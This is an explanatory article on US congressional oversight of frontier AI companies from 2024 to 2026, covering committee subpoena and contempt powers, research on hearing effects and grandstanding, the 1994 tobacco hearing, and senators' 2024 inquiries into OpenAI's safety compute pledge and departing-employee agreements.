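# Congressional oversight hearings on frontier AI risk, 2024 to 2026

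## What powers does Congress have over AI companies?

Between 2024 and 2026, committees of the United States Congress held hearings on the most capable artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. Members asked former employees, researchers and executives how soon AI might match or surpass people, whether people could lose control of it, and how the companies were managing the danger. The starting point was a May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes it as the first hearing that he and Senator Josh Hawley held on the subject.

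Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and to the companies that build them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though two witnesses at the same hearing may define it differently. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI. Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, described it in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* as AI that is "better than the best humans at everything". An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little step-by-step direction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

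Experts disagree about how seriously to take the risk of an AI takeover. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers that risk overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read and see.

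Congress can investigate AI companies without an AI statute. The Supreme Court treats the power to investigate as part of the power to legislate. The investigative power covers private companies as well as government agencies, provided that a committee pursues a legislative purpose and stays within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it.

### Letters, invitations and interviews

A committee usually starts with a letter asking for documents, written answers or a staff briefing. The letter isn't legally binding, but companies comply more often than that would suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes informal contacts and voluntary compliance as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. However, the company chooses what to hand over. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress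 needs some means of compulsion partly because volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete."

An executive can decline an invitation to testify. Altman did so in September 2026, according to the subcommittee chairman's account in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. An executive who accepts will normally send a written statement in advance and read a short version aloud, though this is a custom rather than a right. Members then take turns asking questions, often for five minutes each. The witness may bring a lawyer and may invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but cannot cross-examine other witnesses or insist on presenting evidence. Most hearings are public, according to the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ*, so reporters, investors and voters can also hear the answers.

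With only five minutes each, members have little time to pursue an evasive answer. After the hearing, they can send the witness written questions, called questions for the record. The answers become part of the official record, and Glassman, a congressional analyst, lists members' questions among the contents of the printed hearing volumes. A company can legally ignore these questions unless the committee issues a subpoena.

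Committees can also question people privately. In a transcribed interview, the witness comes voluntarily and a reporter takes down every word. A deposition is similar, but the witness speaks under oath and the committee can compel attendance. For the 119th Congress (2025–2026), the House authorized all its standing committees except Rules to take depositions, and committee lawyers may conduct them without any member present. Private questioning seems well suited to a technical subject. The Congressional Research Service notes that witnesses may speak more candidly, and that staff can find out before a public hearing which people know the facts.

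### Subpoenas and contempt

A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. It is the first of these steps that a private company cannot lawfully ignore without a valid legal excuse, such as privilege. Who can issue one depends on the committee.

In the House, a committee chair can usually issue a subpoena alone. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) describes the conditions, which vary by committee. The chair of Energy and Commerce must notify the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) and consult that member 72 hours ahead where practicable. At Science and at Homeland Security, the period is 24 hours. The Judiciary chair must show the ranking member a draft at least a day ahead, except in an emergency. The select committee on China has no such requirement. A ranking member who objects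 cannot stop any of these chairs from issuing a subpoena.

Most Senate committees give the ranking member more say over subpoenas. The Judiciary chair needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The Commerce chair also needs the ranking member's approval, but silence for 72 hours counts as approval, and the committee can override a refusal by vote. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Commerce, wanted authority to issue subpoenas alone, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), but the committee's current rules still provide for the ranking member's approval. The Republican chair of Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs did gain unilateral subpoena power, which Bloomberg Law described as a major expansion with possible consequences for any regulated business. That chair must give 72 hours' notice, but can waive the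 wait by certifying that the matter is urgent.

A subpoena for a company's safety-test records would need the support of the ranking member or a committee majority at Senate Judiciary, but only one signature at Senate Homeland Security. AP's *Nvidia CEO faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling* reported that the chair of Senate Banking said he was willing to subpoena the board of the chipmaker Nvidia. His committee's rules required the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote.

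Courts will rarely hear a company's challenge to a subpoena before Congress tries to enforce it. A company that objects must generally refuse to comply, risk an enforcement action, and raise its objections there. It has more room to sue first when a committee seeks its records from someone else, such as a bank. Some objections have succeeded. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a witness because the committee had a mandate to investigate lobbying of Congress and had exceeded it by looking into efforts to sway public opinion. Confidentiality is a weaker objection, since federal courts have held that private parties may not withhold documents from Congress merely because a law restricts their release to the public, though a committee may agree to redactions.

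Willful refusal to obey a valid subpoena is contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee reports the refusal to its chamber, and the chamber by longstanding practice votes on a citation, which then goes to a United States attorney. This process punishes the witness but doesn't necessarily produce the documents. A civil lawsuit is more likely to produce them, because a witness who defies a judge's order risks contempt of court. A federal statute expressly provides for such suits by the Senate. The House has no equivalent statute but has sued successfully.

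Neither route is quick or fully under Congress's control. The House's suit to make former White House counsel Donald McGahn testify was before the appeals court in early 2020 and ended in 2021 with a closed-door interview. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to bring a case. Its best-known refusals involve officials who were protecting a president's confidential communications, a defense that an AI executive would not normally have. Still, a company the administration favors presumably has less to fear from a criminal referral. Each chamber also retains the power to arrest an uncooperative witness and hold him until he answers, but neither appears to have used it since the 1930s.

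### When a false answer is a crime

Lying to a congressional committee can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath. A sworn witness who willfully gives false testimony on a material matter commits perjury if enough members are present, normally two in a House committee and one in a Senate committee. Most statements to committees are unsworn, but a separate statute makes it a crime to give willfully false information in any investigation or review that a committee has authorized, with a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Congressional Research Service reads that law as broad enough to cover interviews with staff. It less clearly covers a reply to a single senator who writes without a committee's authority. A third statute, on obstruction, makes it a crime to corruptly conceal, alter or destroy documents that a committee is seeking.

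A company may decline to answer a letter, but it may not lie in response to a committee's inquiry. These laws do not prohibit vague answers. Congress cannot prosecute anyone itself and can only refer the matter to the Justice Department.

### Why the minority cannot compel

Only a committee's chair or a majority vote can authorize a subpoena, and the majority party controls both. Individual members may investigate on their own, but they can only ask for information, as any member of the public can. House rules let the minority call witnesses of its choosing at a hearing but not force them to attend. A statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, demand information without a committee vote, but only from executive agencies, not companies. Since 2023, the House has required its committee's chair to be among the seven.

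Senators in the minority have more leverage than their House counterparts because they can delay business that the majority wants. In most Senate committees, the ranking member can also obstruct or bargain by withholding agreement to a subpoena. A minority that wants an AI company's internal records must still persuade the chair, win over some members of the majority, or wait for an election.

### From a hearing to a statute

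The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes legislative hearings, which gather information on one or more measures, from oversight hearings, which in the strict sense review how the executive branch carries out policy. It classes hearings on alleged wrongdoing, including by private companies, as investigative. In practice, the labels overlap. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee titled its AI hearings "Oversight of AI" although their subject was an industry, and "oversight hearing" is still used in this wider sense to mean one that examines conduct or a problem with no particular bill before the committee.

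No hearing obliges a committee to act afterward. If members want a law, one of them introduces a bill, and the chamber's leadership refers it to one or more committees. A committee may then hold a markup, a meeting where it amends the bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Many bills stall at or before markup.

The House can pass a bill by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans began the 119th Congress with 53 seats, so a contested AI bill needed support from both parties. The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks this. Both chambers must approve the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Anyone drafting binding rules had to consider a veto, since President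 Donald Trump had opted for a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, according to TVW.

Sponsors can avoid some of these hurdles by attaching their proposal to a bill that has to pass. In late 2026, lawmakers were negotiating to add chip export limits to the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A proposal attached this way may become law without its own hearing, which makes it harder to credit any hearing with the result.

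### The committees and the main hearings

Several committees share responsibility for AI. Senate Judiciary's technology subcommittee claimed jurisdiction because it handles legal issues raised by new technologies, and it had reached its sixth AI hearing of that Congress by September 2024. Senate Commerce approached AI as a matter of science and industry, and Senate Homeland Security as a security threat. In the House, Energy and Commerce took up consumer protection, Science covered research and technical standards, Homeland Security dealt with cyberattacks, and the select committee on China focused on competition between states. The select committee can investigate and issue subpoenas but cannot send legislation to the floor. Because the committees' work overlaps, a company may face several of them in quick succession. Within three days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions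 from leaders of two House committees in private and from a Senate committee in public, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Party control determined who chaired the hearings. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so Blumenthal, a Democrat, presided over the hearing of former insiders recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). Josh Hawley, a Republican, was the ranking member. Republicans controlled both chambers in the 119th Congress, and Hawley chaired the Senate's hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026. Democrats made sweeping gains in the November 2026 elections, ahead of the new Congress in January 2027.

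| Date | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | Accounts from former insiders at OpenAI and Google, among others |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | American competitiveness in AI, with Altman as a witness |
| June 25, 2025 | House select committee on China | AI competition with China |
| September 16, 2025 | Senate Judiciary, crime subcommittee | Harm to children from AI chatbots |
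| November 18, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, oversight subcommittee | Risks and benefits of AI chatbots |
| December 17, 2025 | House Homeland Security, two subcommittees | AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity |
| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI agents and the Hugging Face break-in |
| December 3, 2026 | Senate Banking | Nvidia chips reaching China |

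## How can one tell whether a hearing changed anything?

A hearing can change which problems lawmakers work on, which laws they pass, or what the public knows. It can also give members and witnesses useful publicity without doing any of these. Each outcome would leave different evidence in the AI hearings.

| Account | What one would expect to find | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | More hearings on frontier AI risk, new bills, and members who had not worked on the subject before | Interest was already rising |
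| Lawmaking | Proposals or wording from the hearing in an enacted statute | The sponsor had drafted the text beforehand |
| Information | Facts, documents or commitments that were not public before | The witness repeated published material |
| Theater | None of the above, but video clips and fundraising appeals | Members also publicize hearings that achieve something |

A hearing can meet several of the first three tests at once, and it counts as theater only if it meets none. Theater is therefore the hardest account to establish, because some effects take years to appear.

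### Why timing does not show cause

A change that follows a hearing might have happened without it, because committees tend to hold hearings on problems that are already attracting attention.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members prefer fire alarms because they save time and direct members to problems that somebody cares about. A Congress that conducts few routine reviews is therefore not necessarily neglecting oversight.

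The argument was about agencies, and it fits AI companies less well. Outsiders often cannot see what happens inside a lab, so the alarm has to come from an insider, as it did when Frances Haugen testified about Facebook in 2021, or from an accident too public to hide. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists whistleblowers first among the people whose allegations Congress responds to. If Congress oversees AI in this way, its hearings should follow resignations, break-ins and deaths rather than a regular schedule. But those events also produce news coverage, lawsuits and bills, so when a bill follows a hearing about a break-in, the break-in may have caused both.

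Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study how governments divide their attention. Washington Monthly's *Low Information Lawmakers* (2015) summarizes their view that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts, when a new way of describing a problem upsets the existing arrangement. If frontier AI risk were going through such a burst, one would expect hearings on it to multiply, spread to new committees and attract members with no previous record on AI. A hearing could equally help start the burst or result from it.

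Counting AI hearings would exaggerate the attention that Congress paid to frontier risk. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four in one week of September 2025, including one on whether federal law should override state AI rules. FABBS's *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026) reports that two House committees held AI hearings on January 14, 2026, one on students and workers and the other on the administration's AI Action Plan. These hearings show that Congress was interested in AI, but not that it was interested in whether people might lose control of it.

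A hearing's subject also depends on its chair. On December 1, 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists four witnesses: the mathematician Terence Tao, executives from Generate:Biomedicines and Rhodium Scientific, and the head of the organization A11yVets. Two months earlier, Hawley's Senate subcommittee had examined rogue AI agents. Republicans chaired both panels, and the risks of AI had not gone away between the two hearings. The subjects differed because the chairs wanted to discuss different things, so neither hearing is good evidence of what Congress as a whole thought about AI.

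Sometimes a chair holds a hearing to advance a decision already under way. Representative Darrell Issa described the September 2025 House Judiciary hearing on state AI laws as "perhaps the last" before a markup, and the Republican witnesses argued for overriding those laws. If the committee had then approved a bill to do so, the approval would not have shown that the testimony had persuaded it.

There are too few frontier AI hearings to measure their effect statistically, so it is more useful to compare the dates of bill drafts and testimony. If a bill's text existed before a hearing, the hearing did not inspire it, though it may have won the bill some cosponsors. The case for influence is much stronger when a proposal first appears in a witness's testimony and a senator who attended later introduces it in similar words.

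### Who testifies and what they add

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023), the largest study of witnesses, covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It sorts the witnesses into 18 types by the organization they represented. Government officials made up 25 percent, corporate witnesses about 9 percent, witnesses from think tanks and universities 8 percent, and individual citizens less than 3 percent. The number of witnesses has fallen to roughly a fifth of its peak in the late 1970s.

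A study of House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 compared witnesses' contributions by counting words associated with analysis, such as those common in requests for data or explanations. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and unaffiliated citizens and religious representatives the lowest. The gap was modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official used about 32 more analytical words than an unaffiliated citizen.

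This measures vocabulary, and a witness can use analytical words without telling a committee anything new, which is a serious limitation for AI hearings. A former laboratory employee with no new employer might be classed as a citizen, the least analytical category, yet know things that no professor or official could. An executive can speak fluently about evaluations and thresholds while repeating what is on the company's website. The information test therefore has to compare each answer with what the company, the press and earlier witnesses had already made public.

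The study offers more direct evidence on how chairs select witnesses. Members can suggest witnesses, but the chair decides whom to invite. At House hearings with no bill attached, committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. At hearings on a specific bill, they called more witnesses overall, from a wider range of groups, and a larger share came from unions, trade associations and membership organizations. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a shift from learning about a subject to learning who supports a bill. This suggests that new technical facts about AI are most likely to emerge before a committee commits to a proposal.

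Congress has also weakened its own ability to find technical witnesses. In 1995, the new Republican majority in the House eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and technology. The House committees that had relied on it most were the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, both of which later held AI hearings. Ban and colleagues compared these two with the other committees before and after the closure, and found that the two invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterward, rather than more to make up for the loss. Apparently committees need some expertise of their own to know whom to ask.

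Committees can find familiar witnesses more easily than new ones. An analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House AI hearings in three months, on competition with China, state regulation and the government's use of AI. Inviting a good witness back is reasonable, but hearings that share a witness may supply less new information than one would expect from three hearings.

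### Problems and solutions

A hearing is more likely to influence a statute if the committee is considering a proposal. Hearings on proposals have become less common. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) used published summaries to classify 21,830 hearings held between 1971 and 2010, more than a third of all those in the period. They recorded whether each hearing focused on a problem, on how an existing policy was working, or on a proposed solution, such as a bill or regulation, and whether the committee heard one side or several.

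Over the whole period, 44 percent of the hearings dealt with proposed solutions, but only 31 percent of science and technology hearings did. The share declined over time in 12 of the 19 policy areas analyzed for trends, and by far the most steeply in science and technology, where it fell about four percentage points with each two-year Congress. But science and technology hearings became more balanced, as the share that heard several viewpoints rose by about two points per Congress. This was unusual, since *Congressional dysfunction* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2016) had found that members were getting more one-sided information overall.

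Both trends call for caution. The sample contains just 309 science and technology hearings, or about 15 per Congress, so reclassifying a single hearing would move that Congress's percentage by more than six points. The study also counted a hearing as balanced if even one witness disagreed with the rest. And the data end in 2010, well before Congress took up frontier AI. Lewallen and colleagues add that fewer hearings on solutions are not bad in themselves, because Congress also has to monitor new problems. They worry more that, as a result, members who know little about a bill will rely on party leaders to tell them what it does.

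By this classification, a hearing on whether AI could escape human control is about a problem. It isn't surprising if such a hearing produces no statutory language, and it may still help bring about a later hearing on a bill. If years of these hearings never lead to a hearing on a bill, the case that they influence lawmaking becomes weak.

No study seems to have coded AI hearings in this way. The earlier ones could be coded using *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues), a dataset of 32,697 hearing records from 1997 to 2024. *CoCoHD* demonstrates the dataset by analyzing statements about energy.

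### Measuring grandstanding

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Ju Yeon Park developed a way to measure grandstanding. Park counts a statement as grandstanding if it praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on policy, or is a question meant to embarrass a witness. The opposite of grandstanding is describing facts or asking questions to get information.

Park studied about a million statements that members made in 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Trained online workers read pairs of passages and chose which was closer to grandstanding. Park used about 30,000 of these comparisons to score 3,000 sample passages, then trained a set of statistical models on most of those passages and used them to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 passages held back from training, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the scores based on the workers' judgments,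 which is good but still allows large errors on individual statements.

Because the same people served in several Congresses, Park could compare each member's scores across Congresses. Under divided government, a member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority. When one party held both the House and the presidency, the difference was 1.3 points. These effects are small, about a seventh and a third of the typical variation in a member's score between Congresses. Chairs' statements scored about four points lower than those of other members, which fits Park's explanation that members make speeches when they lack the power to make policy.

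On this explanation, one would expect Democrats to grandstand somewhat more at the AI hearings of 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. The House committee on China is a select committee, and Park also suggests that such committees may encourage grandstanding because they can't approve bills. But the figures come only from the House, so applying them to senators is an extrapolation.

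Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or existing programs, and they suggest that media coverage can encourage it. A well-publicized hearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore be prone to grandstanding.

Voters appear to reward grandstanding. In an article quoted in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), Park wrote that a member's share of the vote tends to rise when the member grandstands more than in the previous Congress. Few voters watch hearings live, but Park notes in *Supporting Information for Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* that members' remarks reach them through newspapers and other channels. A senator therefore has an electoral reason to post a clip whether or not the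 hearing achieved anything, so the clip alone is poor evidence that the hearing was only for show.

A hearing with a high grandstanding score can still have changed something. A senator who demands that AI companies obtain licenses would score high for taking a position, even if Congress required licenses a month later. So would a senator who embarrasses an executive into a damaging admission. Park's score measures how members speak, so a hearing's effect needs separate evidence.

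### Political pressure without a law

Hearings can also harm the people under investigation. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler, 2014) identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 into specific allegations of executive branch misconduct. It compared the number of days of such hearings each month with the president's approval rating, allowing for the economy, wars and other major events.

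Kriner and Schickler faced the same problem of cause that arises with AI. An unpopular president is an inviting target, so low approval might lead to investigations instead of the reverse. To address this, they used the number of days Congress was in session each month. More days in session allow more hearings but should not themselves affect the president's popularity, so the resulting variation in hearings let them estimate the effect of investigations. More investigation still meant lower approval. In a summary of the research, they said that a sustained investigation could hurt a president as much as a fall in consumer confidence.

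The method assumes that the congressional calendar affects approval only through hearings. A survey experiment provided separate support. People reacted more strongly to allegations attributed to a congressional committee than to identical allegations without that attribution, evidently because a committee's involvement makes a charge more credible.

The 9,761 oversight hearings that contained no specific allegation of misconduct had no such effect. If the finding carries over to companies, a hearing on a particular break-in or a concealed test result should put more pressure on an AI developer than a general discussion of risk. That assumption is doubtful, because a company has no approval rating and does not face an election. But it does have customers, investors and employees, and may change its conduct to keep them. Such a change would not appear in any statute, though the company's announcements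 might reveal it.

### The tobacco hearing of 1994

The best-known hearing of company executives shows how hard it is to apply these tests to a single case. On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven major American tobacco companies each testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. They were appearing before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Fifteen years later, on June 22, 2009, President Barack Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration authority to regulate tobacco products. Waxman had sponsored the bill in the House.

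Congress was paying attention to tobacco before the executives testified, which makes the law harder to attribute to the hearing. In February 1994, the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, raised the possibility of regulating cigarettes as drugs, and in March he testified before the same subcommittee. Waxman had worked on smoking for years before the hearing.

The hearing did more to bring out information. During questioning, the head of Philip Morris agreed to release a former company scientist, Victor DeNoble, from a confidentiality agreement. Two weeks later, DeNoble told the subcommittee about company experiments in which rats pressed levers to obtain nicotine. The executives' denials also became informative once they could be compared with leaked Brown & Williamson documents, which newspapers were reporting on within weeks. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's own lawyer called nicotine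 addictive. The Justice Department investigated possible perjury but charged none of the seven executives.

The statute took years to pass, and most of the steps toward it happened in other institutions. Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. The FDA issued a rule on tobacco in August 1996. The major companies settled with 46 states in 1998. In March 2000, the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco, so only a new law could provide it. The 2009 act then directed the agency to reissue much of its 1996 rule. That part of the act came from the FDA, which had begun its inquiry before the executives testified.

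The tobacco hearing may still have helped. The public remembered the image of seven executives with their right hands raised, which probably made the industry harder to defend, though nobody can say how many votes it added when Congress passed a tobacco statute in 2009. In the summer of 1996 there was still no statute, and an observer could easily have dismissed the hearing as theater. The Senate's hearing of former AI insiders was about that old in December 2026, so it may have been too early to judge that hearing by the legislation it produced.

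## What did senators ask OpenAI in 2024, and what did they learn?

Between July 22 and August 8, 2024, seven senators and one House member sent OpenAI three letters about its safety work and its treatment of departing employees. They were reacting to resignations, leaked contracts and press reports, and none of them had a subpoena. The Senate then held a hearing with former AI insiders in September.

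### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Other safety staff had already left. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that William Saunders resigned on February 15 and Daniel Kokotajlo by April 18. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's later estimate that nearly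 half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six anonymous sources familiar with the Superalignment team, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. Managers also routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

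The pledge was also vague about timing. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect the compute in equal yearly shares or mostly in the fourth year. The words "secured to date" tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's capacity later quadrupled, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 5 percent of the new total.

### Exit agreements and vested equity

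On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing employees. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that the agreement forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay they had already earned.

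Kokotajlo refused to sign. He risked losing equity that Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put at about $2 million and *OpenAI Exodus* put at 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from disclosing its secrets.

Altman apologized in a public post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider described one of them, incorporation papers dated April 10, 2023, that Altman signed for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper wrote that several passages gave that company almost unlimited power over former employees' equity. Altman's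 signature does not prove that he had read those passages.

The documents are more awkward for Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who wrote the company's reply to the senators. Two months earlier, Vox had published a report, excerpted by mhlakhani (2024), that quoted a separation letter Kwon had signed. The letter said departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units.

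### An open letter and a complaint to the SEC

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they mainly cover reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated.

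The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibited criticism about risk and to tolerate open criticism, provided that employees protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry about letting employees decide when those channels had failed. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing that employees should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one existed.

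OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, according to The Decoder. A company hotline does not by itself give employees a way to reach regulators or outside experts, a large part of what the signatories wanted.

On July 1, one or more anonymous whistleblowers who had filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC enforces a rule against impeding people who want to report possible violations to it. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower awards. They also objected that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to keep the agreements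 themselves confidential. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* noted that it was unclear whether the agreements were still in effect.

On July 12, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

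### The five senators' letter

Ten days later, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman with three other Democrats (Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner) and an independent, Angus King. Their letter, published by Schatz's office (2024), contained 12 questions. The senators asked about the compute pledge and the exit agreements. They also asked how OpenAI protected its models from theft, whether independent experts could test them before release, and what misuse the company had found after release. Kwon replied on July 31, almost two weeks before the August 13 deadline.

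| What the senators asked | What Kwon answered | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI honor the 20 percent pledge? | Yes, over multiple years | How much compute safety research had received |
| Will it stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement terms? | Yes, except where the promise was mutual | How many people had mutual agreements |
| Will it remove other financial penalties, such as exclusion from share sales? | It would not cancel vested equity | Whether it could exclude critics from share sales |
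| Have employees raised concerns about cybersecurity? | They had several ways to raise concerns | Apparently, whether any had done so |
| Will government agencies get the next model before release? | OpenAI was negotiating early access for the US AI Safety Institute | Whether the institute could delay a release |

Kwon added that the compute pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company had promised the compute for controlling superintelligence, and "AI safety" is a much broader category that could include work to stop an existing chatbot from giving harmful advice. On Kwon's reading, OpenAI could have kept the pledge even if the Superalignment team had received almost nothing.

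The senators' wording made this answer easier to give. They asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" and left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date", so they did not press the company on how it calculated the share. They also asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the pledge. Kwon said that it did, so he could omit the number and still answer the question.

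Later reporting supported Kahn's sources. Tech Brew, summarizing an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware. The two investigations may have shared sources, so the second may not be independent confirmation. Together they make it very likely that the team received far less than most people thought OpenAI had promised. They do not disprove Kwon's claim about the whole company, because neither measured safety work outside the team. OpenAI could settle that question by publishing the figure. On the most generous reading of the pledge, it has until July 2027 to supply the compute.

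OpenAI's clearest concession was dropping its nondisparagement terms, but it had already announced this to current and former employees in May, after Vox's report and before any of the letters. It sent them a second notice in July. Congressional pressure may have contributed to the second notice, since Senate staff had begun asking OpenAI for records by July 19, though the SEC complaint seems at least as likely a cause. OpenAI kept the terms only in mutual agreements, where it had also promised not to criticize the employee.

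Kwon's answer on equity left a larger gap. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and depended largely on tender offers, which are sales the company arranges. A former employee excluded from these sales would still own the shares but might have no way to sell them. The senators evidently understood this, because they asked about tender offers by name. Kwon did not address tender offers and repeated that OpenAI had never canceled vested equity and would not do so.

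OpenAI did more to keep its promise of early government access. On August 29, 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced an agreement with OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. But the institute was not a regulator and could not order OpenAI to withhold a model.

### Grassley, Warren and Trahan

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had obtained the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC, and his office shared it with reporters. His staff asked OpenAI for records on July 19 and again on July 29. On August 1, Grassley (2024) put the request in writing and gave OpenAI two weeks to answer.

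He asked for copies of any revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would help show whether the company had used the consent clause to block anyone, but a low number of requests would have been hard to interpret because employees who feared the clause might never have asked.

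OpenAI responded publicly that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any federal, state or local agency. It also said it had made "important changes" to its departure process, Press Herald reported.

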